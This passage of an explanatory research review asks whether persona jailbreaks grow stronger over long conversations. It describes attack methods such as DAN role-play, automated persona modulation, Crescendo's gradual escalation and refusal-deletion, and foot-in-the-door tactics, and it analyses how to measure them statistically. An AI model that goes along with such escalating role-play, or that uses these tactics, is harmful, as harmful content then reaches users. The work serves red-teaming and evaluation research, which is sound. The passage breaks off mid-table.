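# Do persona jailbreaks grow stronger over a long conversation?

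## Persona jailbreaks and what it would mean for them to compound

A persona jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse by having it play a character who would provide it. For example, a user might ask the model to play an outlaw or a propagandist, then make the forbidden request to that character. "Jailbreak" covers any input that gets past a model's safety training, and role-play is one of the oldest kinds. A single-turn attack is one message with no earlier conversation. A multi-turn attack is spread over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. The attacker usually adapts each message to the last reply.

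The best-known measurements of persona jailbreaks score a single reply. Over a longer conversation, a jailbreak could plausibly compound, with each answer in the persona's voice making the next one easier to get. Whether this can happen depends on what a model carries from one turn to the next.

### What passes from one turn to the next

Only text carries over from one turn of a chat to the next, and the model reads it afresh each time. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who use open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Software strings the messages together, adds markers that show who is speaking, and finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without that last marker, some models carry on writing the user's message.

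OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". OpenAI charges for the earlier turns again as input, even when its servers link the replies together. Developers who use Claude also send the whole history with every message, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, though a trial feature now lets the server hold it for a few minutes. The earlier assistant turns don't have to come from the model, so a researcher can write them, placing nine turns of invented character talk or nine turns of refusals before the same final question.

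So any build-up has to act through the conversation history, meaning all the earlier turns, which the model rereads each time it writes a reply. Unlike a person worn down by an hour of nagging, a model is not affected by the passing of time itself. Given the same text, its chance of complying is the same whether that text built up over an afternoon or a program pasted it in all at once.

What that text contains varies from product to product. Recent Claude models keep their earlier "thinking", the working they write out before an answer, as part of the input to later turns, while older ones drop it; Anthropic's *Context windows* lists which models keep it. The input also has a maximum length, up to a million tokens for current Claude models. Near that limit, the server can replace early turns with a summary, and a chat app can discard the oldest messages first. A persona that the user set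 up in the first message may then survive only as a line in a summary, or not at all. Even text that stays in place has less influence as the input grows, since accuracy and recall get worse. A persona in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation, is less likely to be deleted, but the amount of text after it still grows.

### Why a role can pull against refusal

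Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text written by and about all sorts of people, real and fictional, and becomes able to continue text in any of their voices. Post-training then shapes how it answers users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe post-training as selecting and refining one of these characters, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it helps explain persona jailbreaks. During post-training, developers use ratings from people or other models to train the model to decline harmful requests. If refusing is partly a habit of the Assistant, users can get around it by asking for a different character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, conclude from the internal activity of three open models that post-training ties a model to the Assistant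 only loosely.

An older explanation, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), does not involve characters. Developers train a model to predict text well, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can set these "competing objectives" against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely piece of text. A role creates both conflicts, because it comes with detailed instructions about how to behave and fixes how the reply should begin, after which a refusal would read as an odd change of course. In one test, an attack that dictated a compliant opening for GPT-4's reply led the model to give harmful information. The model stopped doing so when the dictated opening was replaced with a plain greeting.

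That result concerns how the opening words of a single reply make the rest more likely to continue in the same way. The idea that persona jailbreaks compound extends this across replies, so that earlier answers in the conversation have the same effect on later ones. This is an extrapolation, because a new user message comes between replies and the model has another chance to decline.

Some evidence suggests that a role affects more than refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a defence that strengthens the internal signal associated with refusing. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, this defence raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, another small model, strengthening refusal while also suppressing a separate signal for the persona reduced the success rate to 17.5%, lower than strengthening refusal alone did. On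 Mistral, about half the attacks still succeeded against the combined defence.

### From "Do Anything Now" to automated personas

Users were writing persona jailbreaks before researchers named the attack. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. The earliest large family, which first appears in their data on 8 January 2023, asked ChatGPT to become "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), a character free of its maker's rules. The most typical DAN prompt also included instructions in case the model slipped out of character, so its writers evidently doubted that the role would last by itself.

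Shen and colleagues tested 55 of these prompts on GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a judge rules the model complied with) was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. By the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 70% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the patch was easy to get around. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

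Writing a good persona by hand took hours. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent characters suited to each of 43 kinds of harmful request and to write prompts that made a model adopt them. These prompts raised GPT-4's rate of harmful replies from 0.23% to 42.48%. The same prompts produced harmful replies 61.03% of the time on Claude 2 and 35.92% of the time on Vicuna-33B, an open model. The judge used to identify harmful replies missed about a third of them, so the true rates were probably higher.

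Shah and colleagues scored only the first reply after each harmful request, but they thought the conversation mattered. They presented the persona as a way to start an unrestricted chat that could help a user through a task with many steps. They also said their automated attack did worse than manual ones partly because they scored a single response, while a manual attacker can use a whole conversation. When a person assisted the automated attack, they could get harmful replies to almost every request. However, that person could also edit the persona and the prompt, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the longer conversation.

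### How strong the attack is in a single turn

A persona prompt alone can still jailbreak open models. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 persona-question pairs from the prompts of Shah's group and gave them to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. Without the persona, 0.5% to 4.5% were harmful.

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (July 2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved persona descriptions over 40 generations, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the resulting persona cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of replies judged harmful rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%, because the model mostly gave evasive answers instead of refusing. The persona had a much larger effect on success when combined with an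 attack that rewrites the request persuasively, raising that attack's success rate from 48.1% to 68.1%.

The two studies' results probably differ because of the personas they used. Shah's group designed each persona to want the thing requested, whereas Zhang's personas were general temperaments unrelated to any request. The choice of score matters at least as much. In Zhang's experiment, almost all of the attack's effect on refusals came in the first turn, but very little of its effect on harmful content did.

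Older jailbreak prompts, such as DAN-style role-play, now rarely work on the strongest commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play, on two Anthropic models, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judge models called the reply harmful. By that measure, 0.17% of attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These rates pool all six disguises, so they don't show how often role-play alone succeeded. Custom-written persuasion in a single message, which can include role-play, succeeded more often, at 3.00% on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, which was tested with a different attacker model.

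These starting rates limit what a longer conversation can show. If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests in the first turn, later turns can add at most 20 percentage points, and the remaining requests are the ones the model refused. *PsychJail* (2026) studies an automated attacker trained to persuade over up to five turns. Across four target models, the average successful attack took between 1.20 and 1.37 turns, and the median took one. This is partly because training rewarded the attacker for early success, but it means that most of the later turns in those conversations came after the model had complied. An average over whole conversations would therefore combine turns from before and after the attack succeeded.

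When a persona jailbreak rarely works on the first turn, its success rate has plenty of room to rise, but later turns have few in-character answers to build on. If a model refuses 99.9% of first requests, for example, nearly every conversation history consists of refusals. Compounding, if it exists, should be easiest to detect where the first turn succeeds some of the time.

### Three meanings of "compounding"

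In a harmless example of a persona jailbreak, a restaurant's chatbot has instructions to keep the chowder recipe secret. Customers ask it to play a gruff pirate, then ask the pirate what goes in the chowder.

Compounding can mean that more requests have succeeded by turn ten than by turn one. Suppose a hundred customers try, and 30 have the recipe after the first turn and 60 by the tenth. This figure, the cumulative success, counts every customer who has succeeded at least once, so it can never fall. It would rise even if every question had the same chance of succeeding, regardless of the pirate talk before it.

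A stricter claim is that the same request succeeds more often after a longer history. Suppose one group of customers asks the pirate for the recipe straight away, and another asks in exactly the same words after nine turns of sea stories. If the pirate gives it to 30% of the first group and 50% of the second, the stories have made compliance more likely. Only an increase like this, caused by the conversation history and not by extra attempts or better wording, is compounding in the proper sense.

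"Compound" can also mean that the model becomes more firmly the character. A chatbot playing a pirate might swear more oaths each turn and, by turn ten, no longer mention that it is a chatbot. This wouldn't necessarily make it easier to get the recipe, since a gruff pirate might be less willing to share it than a polite assistant. The chatbot could also drop the accent at turn six and list the ingredients in ordinary assistant prose. A study that scores how pirate-like the replies sound therefore doesn't measure whether the chatbot reveals the recipe.

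Researchers disagree about how a long conversation affects a persona jailbreak. One view is that the jailbreak grows stronger because the model's earlier in-character answers serve as precedent, making similar replies more likely. Another is that extra turns mainly give the attacker more chances to try and to reword requests, so total successes rise even though the model is no easier to manipulate at turn ten than it was at the start. A third is that the persona fades as the conversation grows and the model gradually returns to its default behaviour, which would make the jailbreak strongest in its opening turns.

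## How escalation across turns is measured

To test whether a persona jailbreak grows stronger over a conversation, a study has to separate a rise in the chance of compliance from a rise in the number of tries. Cumulative success mixes the two. Per-turn success, the chance of success at a given turn among attempts that have not yet succeeded, comes closer to measuring the jailbreak's strength. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed at the first turn and 14 of the remaining 70 succeed at the second, cumulative success rises from 30% to 44% while per-turn success falls from 30% to 20%.

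### More attempts, more successes

Suppose every attempt at a request has the same chance p of working, whatever came before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one has worked after k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a request's chance of success stays at 10% on every attempt, it will succeed at least once within five attempts 41% of the time and within ten attempts 65% of the time.

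Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and checked it against earlier jailbreak data, in which attackers sent many altered versions of 159 harmful requests to Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. Each attempt was independent, with no earlier conversation that could have made it more likely to succeed.

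The formula makes some impressive results hard to interpret. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, July 2025) describes an automated attacker that disguises a harmful request, reads the target model's reply and, if a judge model counts the attempt as a failure, writes a new message in the same conversation. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on 35% of requests with one turn and 86% with five. *AutoAdv* concludes that long exchanges seem to "erode" the model's defences.

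The attack stops at its first success or after five turns, so the 86% is the cumulative success rate by turn five. If every request had a 35% chance of succeeding at each turn, five independent attempts would reach 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%, slightly more than the 86% reached in conversation.

But real requests vary in difficulty, which changes the answer. Suppose half of them succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. The first turn still gives 35% on average. After five independent attempts, 99% of the easy requests and 41% of the hard ones have succeeded, or 70% overall. On that assumption, 86% is far more than repetition alone would produce, so something must have improved from turn to turn. With a milder split, half at 45% and half at 25%, independent attempts give 86%. Reddy and colleagues report only pooled rates, so we can't tell from the headline figures which case is closer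 to the truth, or whether the conversation history had any effect.

For a given first-turn average, unequal difficulty always lowers the later total. A result above the equal-difficulty line (88% in this example) would therefore show that the chance of success had risen for at least some requests, but not that the conversation history caused the rise. AutoAdv's attacker analyzes each refusal before rewording, adjusts the randomness of its own writing, and stores phrasings that worked on other requests. These steps could improve its messages even if the target model received each one in a fresh chat.

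### Why per-turn success can fall when no request has changed

Per-turn success rates also mislead when a study pools requests of unequal difficulty, because the easier requests tend to succeed and leave the pool sooner. Suppose 50 requests each have a 60% chance of success at every turn and another 50 each have a 10% chance. On average, 30 easy requests and 5 hard ones succeed at the first turn, a rate of 35%. Of the 20 easy and 45 hard requests that remain, an average of 12 easy and 4.5 hard ones succeed at the second turn, a rate of 25%. The rate falls even though no individual request's chance of success has changed.

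| Turn | Cumulative success, all requests at 35% | Per-turn success, all requests at 35% | Cumulative success, half at 60% and half at 10% | Per-turn success, half at 60% and half at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 35% | 52% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 35% | 60% | 18% |
| 4 | 82% | 35% | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 35% | 70% | 12% |

Someone who saw only the last column might mistake a selection effect for the model growing more resistant or the persona fading.

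If no request's chance of success changes between turns, pooled per-turn success can stay level or fall, but it can't rise except through random noise. A clear rise therefore means that some chances went up, while a fall is ambiguous. Per-turn success, calculated from the cumulative figures in *PsychJail*, falls over the first three turns on three models: from 67% to 34% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 64% to 44% to 6% on Gemma 2 9B, and from 71% to 67% to 23% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Mistral 7B, it rises from 63% to 76% and then drops to 28%. Selection can't explain the rise, so either the conversation history or a better-chosen second message made success more likely. The falls are harder to interpret, partly because the attacker's reward for early success encourages it to send its strongest message early.

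Selection matters more when requests vary more in difficulty, and in practice they vary a lot. Schaeffer's group found that a small number of very hard requests slowed the pooled curve for most of the models they studied, even though each request followed the simple formula. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request eventually succeeded against it, so no group of very hard requests remained to slow the curve.

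Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation directly. They treat each request's chance of success as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. It follows from their model that after n failed attempts the average chance among the remaining requests is

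α / (α + β + n)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average chance of success of 9% at the first attempt and 3% after ten failures. Using 100 attempts per request, the fitted model predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which assumed that each request's true success rate equalled its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalisation did worse than a trained attack on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. So one attack can overtake another through repeated attempts alone, without any conversation.

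Selection can also bias comparisons between short and long attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attack prompts, compares them with single-turn prompts for the same harmful aims and finds that the advantage of the multi-turn versions grows with the number of turns. But the benchmark groups prompts by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed. Aims that needed six turns are probably also harder to achieve in one, which would widen the gap in the longer groups whether or not the extra history weakened the model's resistance. The single-turn prompts also came from a different attack generator, so the two sets of prompts differ in more than length.

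### Designs that separate history from extra attempts

The simplest improvement is to allow single-message and multi-turn attacks the same number of model calls, for example by comparing a five-turn conversation with five separate one-message attempts. Many comparisons don't do this. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They compared a single harmful instruction with an attack that could try up to ten plans of up to ten turns each, and they scored the best plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for completing harmful tasks rose from 16.0 to 32.3 out of 100. This is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but the multi-turn attack could use as many as a hundred messages, while the single instruction used one.

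Giving the attacker the same number of attempts in one conversation as in separate chats doesn't control for what it learns along the way. An attacker in a conversation reads each reply and adjusts, whereas five separate attempts may be five unrelated guesses. A better-controlled design shows the attacker all its earlier failed attempts in both conditions and varies only whether they stay in the target model's context. Any remaining difference then comes from keeping the attack in one conversation. The messages still won't match exactly, because a message that refers to an earlier answer makes no sense in a new chat.

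Another approach is to send each request in many fresh conversations, estimate its chance of success, apply the formula to each request separately and average the results. This predicts the success rate for the actual set of requests if conversation history had no effect, and researchers can compare it with the rate in real conversations. The method needs many samples per request. A request with a 5% chance of success will fail all ten of ten attempts about 60% of the time, so small samples can't distinguish hard requests from impossible ones. If the real conversations succeed more often than predicted, rewording could still be the reason. Selection can also still occur within a single request, because some conversations start better than others and end sooner, leaving the ones that started badly.

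Asking the same final question after histories of different lengths, as with the pirate's sea stories, avoids several of these problems. The attacker can't improve the wording, and no request drops out of the sample early, so each one contributes a result at every length. Studies of persona fading use the same design to check whether a model still stays in character after a long conversation.

It is hard to tell which feature of the longer history mattered. Nine turns of sea stories add in-character replies, but they also add text, put more distance between the final question and the original instructions, and give the model a record of having been cooperative. A good experiment needs comparison histories of the same length, such as nine turns of ordinary small talk or nine turns in which the pirate refuses requests. Invented replies may not resemble anything the model would write, and recorded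 replies reintroduce selection bias if the researcher keeps only conversations in which the model went along with the role for nine turns. Because the final question is fixed, the experiment can't measure how a skilled attacker would use the replies.

Researchers can also rerun finished attacks with parts removed or hidden. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) uses replays, which drop the earliest attacker messages and run the rest in a new conversation with fresh replies. A replay tests whether the later messages need the earlier ones to work, but not whether the attacker could have found the later messages without those earlier turns. Masking hides the model's earlier replies and keeps the user's messages, which isolates the influence of the replies but makes the conversation unnatural.

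### What survival analysis adds

Survival analysis is well suited to measuring how many turns pass before a jailbreak succeeds. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. For jailbreaks, the event is the first successful jailbreak, and time is measured in turns. A conversation that reaches the turn limit without a jailbreak is "censored", meaning the researcher knows only that the model went at least that many turns without being jailbroken.

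In this vocabulary, per-turn success is the hazard, h(t). The chance of getting past turn t without a jailbreak is the product of the chances of surviving each turn up to it:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is p at every turn, the probability of surviving through turn t is (1 − p)^t, and the probability of at least one success by then is 1 − (1 − p)^t, as in the earlier formula. Survival analysis extends that formula to cases where the chance of success changes from turn to turn.

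Survival curves are usually drawn with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies together the survival rates observed at each turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that handle images as well as text, uses it on dialogues of up to ten turns and counts a failure at the first reply whose safety score drops below a threshold. The base models' survival often fell below 50%, while the models given the safety training lasted longer. The estimate is useful for comparing two models. But if every conversation has the same turn limit and ends early only on failure, it equals one minus the cumulative attack success rate, and likewise doesn't account for the extra attempts in a longer conversation.

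Regression models relate the hazard to features of the conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2025) applied several of them to 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages pressing it to change its answer. The event was the model's first wrong answer, not a jailbreak. The hazard was much higher when the meaning changed abruptly between consecutive user messages. For GPT-4o, it was about 4.7 times as high for each unit of change on the paper's scale.

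Accumulated change over the conversation appeared to be protective, and Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt when a conversation moves gradually. Another possible explanation is that accumulated change is a running total, so longer conversations have more of it. One of their two main types of statistical model uses a summary of each whole conversation, so in that analysis long survival may be producing the high total. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed soonest, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. Counting in-character replies in jailbreak conversations has the same problem, because that count also grows with every turn survived.

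Differences in difficulty are easier to handle. Talokar's group fitted a version of the Cox model, a standard survival regression, that gives each harmful request its own baseline hazard, so each request is compared only with itself under other conditions. They used it to compare languages and found, for instance, that Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Telugu than in English. However, they measured time in whole attack plans, so the analysis doesn't show whether a model is easier to jailbreak at turn eight of a conversation than at turn two. A study of compounding could keep the separate baselines, measure time in turns, and add the number of earlier in-character replies as a predictor. Even then, a conversation may contain many such replies because the model was willing from the start, a possibility that only an experiment that sets the conversation history can rule out.

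### MT-JailBench: which parts of an attack matter

Most multi-turn attacks come with their own turn limits, retry rules and judges. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) rebuilt five of them from interchangeable parts. One part sets the strategy, another writes the messages, another rewrites messages that failed, and a control policy decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. An evaluator scores the replies. The researchers could then keep the budget and evaluator fixed while swapping the other parts one at a time. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

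In the generous setting, each attack ran much as its inventors had described, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the restricted setting it had at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, Zhang and colleagues compared each attack's success according to its own judge with its success when three judges all had to agree. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Restricted budget, own judge | Generous budget, all three judges | Restricted budget, all three judges |
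| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

Chain of Attack had the highest success rate when each attack was tested under its own conditions, but Crescendo had the highest when all attacks had the same budget and judge. Crescendo steers a harmless conversation step by step towards the harmful request. Foot-in-the-Door builds up from small requests, and its success rate fell by 69 points from stricter judging alone. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer restart with a new approach. GPT-5 was much more resistant under the strict conditions, with success rates between 7.6% and 25.2%.

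The researchers controlled for budget and judging, then started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks. Replacing the part that writes the messages made the most difference, with every substitute reducing success substantially. Changes to rewriting and control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the previous reply, whereas the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The researchers suggest that this may explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming lead. Because every swap began from Crescendo, the test may favour parts that fit well with the rest of Crescendo.

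Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs multiple strategies. X-Teaming lists distinct plans and tries them in turn. Crescendo uses a single plan, but randomness in its writing makes each run different. Over repeated runs, the two eventually performed about equally well, though Crescendo reached that level faster. Combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rewriting and control beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models.

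These results suggest that much of the reported gain comes from extra search and better wording, but they don't rule out an effect of conversation history. An attacker that reads the target's replies may do better because it has learned from them or because the earlier turns have made the target more likely to comply. MT-JailBench can't separate these explanations because it has no condition in which the attacker sees the earlier turns and the target doesn't. It also doesn't isolate persona attacks, although a persona can be part of an attack's strategy.

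### Judge errors and wandering requests

Every measure so far depends on a judge, and a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of refusals as successes, independently at each turn, and the run stops at the first flagged reply. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attack that never works will then appear to succeed on 14% of requests within five turns and 26% within ten.

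Missed successes distort the measured timing of a jailbreak. If the model complies at turn one and the judge misses it, the attack continues and the success is recorded at turn two or later, so the model seems to have given way gradually. The judge in the 2023 persona-modulation experiments missed about a third of harmful replies, so it would often have caused this error in a multi-turn study.

The same judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) repeatedly scored four automated attacks using judges whose verdicts included some randomness. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one cut success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For Crescendo, measured success under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge's randomness switched off and 32% with it turned up. The test set had only ten requests, but the 54-point difference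 is larger than most of the multi-turn effects that researchers are trying to explain.

Searching replies for refusal phrases avoids the need for a judge model but creates other errors. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this method gave higher success rates than a judge model did. The problem is especially likely with persona attacks, because a model can dodge the question in character without using a standard refusal phrase, and the reply is then counted as a success even though it doesn't provide what the attacker asked for.

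It helps to have people check samples of the judges' decisions, as Talokar's group did. When their judge marked a step of the harmful plan as completed, it was right 99% of the time, and it caught 94% of the steps that the reviewers counted as completed. A study of compounding needs separate error rates for early and late turns, because the judge may do worse on long, theatrical replies than on short early ones. If false alarms become more common as the role-play gets more elaborate, the result will look just like compounding.

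Measured escalation also depends on how much of the conversation the judge reads. A judge that sees only the latest reply can miss harmful content spread over several turns. A judge that reads the whole conversation can count that content, but may attribute information to the final turn that the model gave earlier.

Finally, the request itself can drift. An attacker who keeps softening a question to get past refusals may end up asking something harmless. Reddy and colleagues noticed this with AutoAdv, whose rewritten messages could turn a request for instructions into a question about well-known past incidents, so they told the attacker to keep the original aim. A judge that compares the reply only with the latest message will count an answer to the harmless question as a success. AutoAdv's judge compared replies with the original request, which is the right standard, but people did not check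 its verdicts on a large scale. Each extra turn is another chance to drift, so this error grows with the length of the conversation. Asking the same final question in every conversation prevents it.

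## The view that history strengthens the manipulation

On this view, whether a model refuses a request depends on how the request looks in context, and a long conversation gives the attacker time to build that context. A question that looks plainly harmful when asked without any lead-up can look, on the tenth turn, like the next step in something the model has already been helping with.

The restaurant chatbot with the secret chowder recipe shows how this could work. Suppose a customer asks the pirate what sailors eat, then what gives a chowder its smoky taste, then which herbs he can't stand. Each question gets slightly closer to the recipe. The chatbot has to refuse at some point to keep the secret, but no question is clearly the one to refuse. A filter that checks only the latest message has the same problem.

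The answers also stay in the conversation history. By the eighth question, the chatbot has talked freely about the soup seven times, and a refusal would be inconsistent with those answers.

A role adds to the pressure. In a single-turn attack, the user describes a pirate, but the model has not yet written anything as the pirate. After nine turns of sea stories, the history contains the pirate's voice, his opinions and perhaps his grudge against the restaurant's owner. Answering the next question fits the character, while refusing means dropping the character as well as declining the request. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a multi-turn attack succeeds more because of what the conversation has already established, such as what the model has accepted and why the user claims to be asking, than because of any one prompt.

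If they are right, persona jailbreaks should compound in the strict sense, with the same request succeeding more often after a longer history.

### The foot in the door

The argument draws on the foot-in-the-door effect from social psychology. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, in which people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were later much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one.

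One explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has granted a small favour concludes that they are cooperative, and refusing the next favour would contradict that. *Foot In The Door* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models. Like the "competing objectives" explanation, it treats a harmful request as a conflict between helping and staying safe, which an attacker tries to settle in favour of helping. A role does this by changing how the model sees itself, since a villain has no reason to refuse a harmful request. With a series of small requests, the attacker instead builds up a record of cooperation that a refusal would contradict.

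Their case for treating models like people is that models have reproduced the results of several psychology experiments, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, and seem to have stable internal representations of concepts, even moral ones. This is fairly weak support, because the training data may include descriptions of the famous experiments, and giving the same answers as people doesn't require the same mechanism. A model also carries only text forward from the first request, not an attitude as a person does. A simpler explanation is that, in human writing, a speaker who has answered seven questions usually answers the eighth, and a model can continue that pattern without any view of itself.

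Weng and colleagues took whole conversations that their attack had built up against one model, including its replies, and gave them to other models. Histories from Llama 3.1 8B jailbroke Mistral 7B on 76% of requests and GPT-4o mini on 70%. Histories from GPT-4o mini jailbroke Mistral on 85%. The receiving models had never granted the small requests themselves, so the text was enough without their having agreed to anything. A defender of self-perception theory could reply that a model can't tell another model's replies from its own, and so treats them as things it said. The experiment doesn't show how much the history added, because it didn't test the same final requests without a history.

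### Gradual escalation, from Crescendo onwards

In April 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced Crescendo, the attack that made gradual escalation well known, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker moves towards the goal by referring back to the model's own replies. They compared the attack to the foot-in-the-door effect, and thought it worked because models follow patterns and pay particular attention to recent text, especially text the models wrote themselves.

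Researchers running Crescendo by hand, with up to four attempts per task, succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of ten tasks and seven models. A combination counted as a success if any attempt worked, so the extra attempts contributed to the total. When a model refused a question, the researchers usually edited the question and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the history. Their automated version could do this up to ten times in a conversation. A finished Crescendo conversation therefore shows almost unbroken cooperation, the kind of history that should have the most effect if this view is right. But each deleted refusal is also an extra attempt that the final transcript doesn't show.

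A smaller test in the same paper gives better evidence about the effect of the history itself. Russinovich and colleagues took a three-message conversation that had got Llama 2 70B to do something mild, which was to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance that the model would comply with the last message from the probabilities it gave to different opening words for its reply. The chance was 99.9% after both earlier turns and 17.3% when they skipped the first. This is compounding in the strict sense, though in a single example.

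They then changed the last message to name the type of swear word outright instead of pointing back to the model's reply. Success fell below 1%, even though both earlier turns were still in place. So the history had worked by letting the user ask for something without naming it, not by making the model generally more permissive about swearing. An attacker who asks a character a plainly worded harmful question on turn ten gets no benefit from this concealment. For a persona jailbreak to grow stronger over a conversation, the history would have to make the model more willing to answer even explicit requests.

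Wang and colleagues published an automated attack two months before Crescendo. It breaks a refused request into smaller ones, and one version builds up a fictional villain over several turns before asking him the question, which makes it a persona jailbreak. Across eight models, the attack succeeded on an average of 83.9% of 60 harmful questions, while asking directly succeeded on at most 15%. Against Claude 2, it succeeded on 68.3% of the questions, while two automated attacks that rework a single prompt failed on all of them. Because the attack keeps splitting requests and retrying after refusals, these figures also support only the claim that cumulative success rises.

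The 2025 attack by Weng and colleagues did better still. It moves through twelve levels of harmfulness, with three attempts per request, and averages 16 messages to the target. Across seven models, it succeeded on 94% of requests from JailbreakBench, another standard test set, and 91% of those from HarmBench. The best earlier multi-turn attack in their comparison succeeded on 59% and 55%. However, the success rate depends heavily on the judge, and the version rebuilt in MT-JailBench did far worse once three judges had to agree.

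Part of the attack's success also comes from how it recovers from refusals. It deletes the refusal, then either inserts a smaller step or gets the model to revise its previous answer. Without these repairs, escalation still worked more often than not, but success on JailbreakBench fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Weng's group also reports that the average harmfulness of replies rose from 2.32 at the first level to 4.23 at the twelfth, on a five-point scale, and takes this as a sign that the model's safety training weakens along the way. But the questions are designed to become more harmful, so the average would rise even if the model stayed equally willing to answer.

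Their best evidence for an effect of history comes from shortening the conversations. One version kept only the last few messages, which escalate gradually to the final request. The other kept the opening messages and then jumped straight to the same request. With equal numbers of messages, the gradual version worked much better. This comes close to showing compounding in the strict sense, since only the history changed. It also suggests that the build-up can be short. If most of the effect comes from the last four messages, a fifteen-turn conversation may be no more dangerous than a five-turn one, and success did level off once the attack had between nine and twelve levels.

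### The same request with and without a history

The most direct test of this view is to send a model the same message twice, once at the end of a conversation and once alone. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) did this with 1,500 scripted conversations of five messages each. In 1,000 of them, the early messages asked factual questions about a crime and gave a professional reason for asking, and the last message asked for harmful detail. The other 500 led up to a request for an article defending an offensive view. The scripts never changed in response to the model, so better wording or extra attempts cannot explain a difference between the two conditions.

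The table shows the attack success rates:

| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | Illegal activities, after four turns | Offensive content, last message alone | Offensive content, after four turns |
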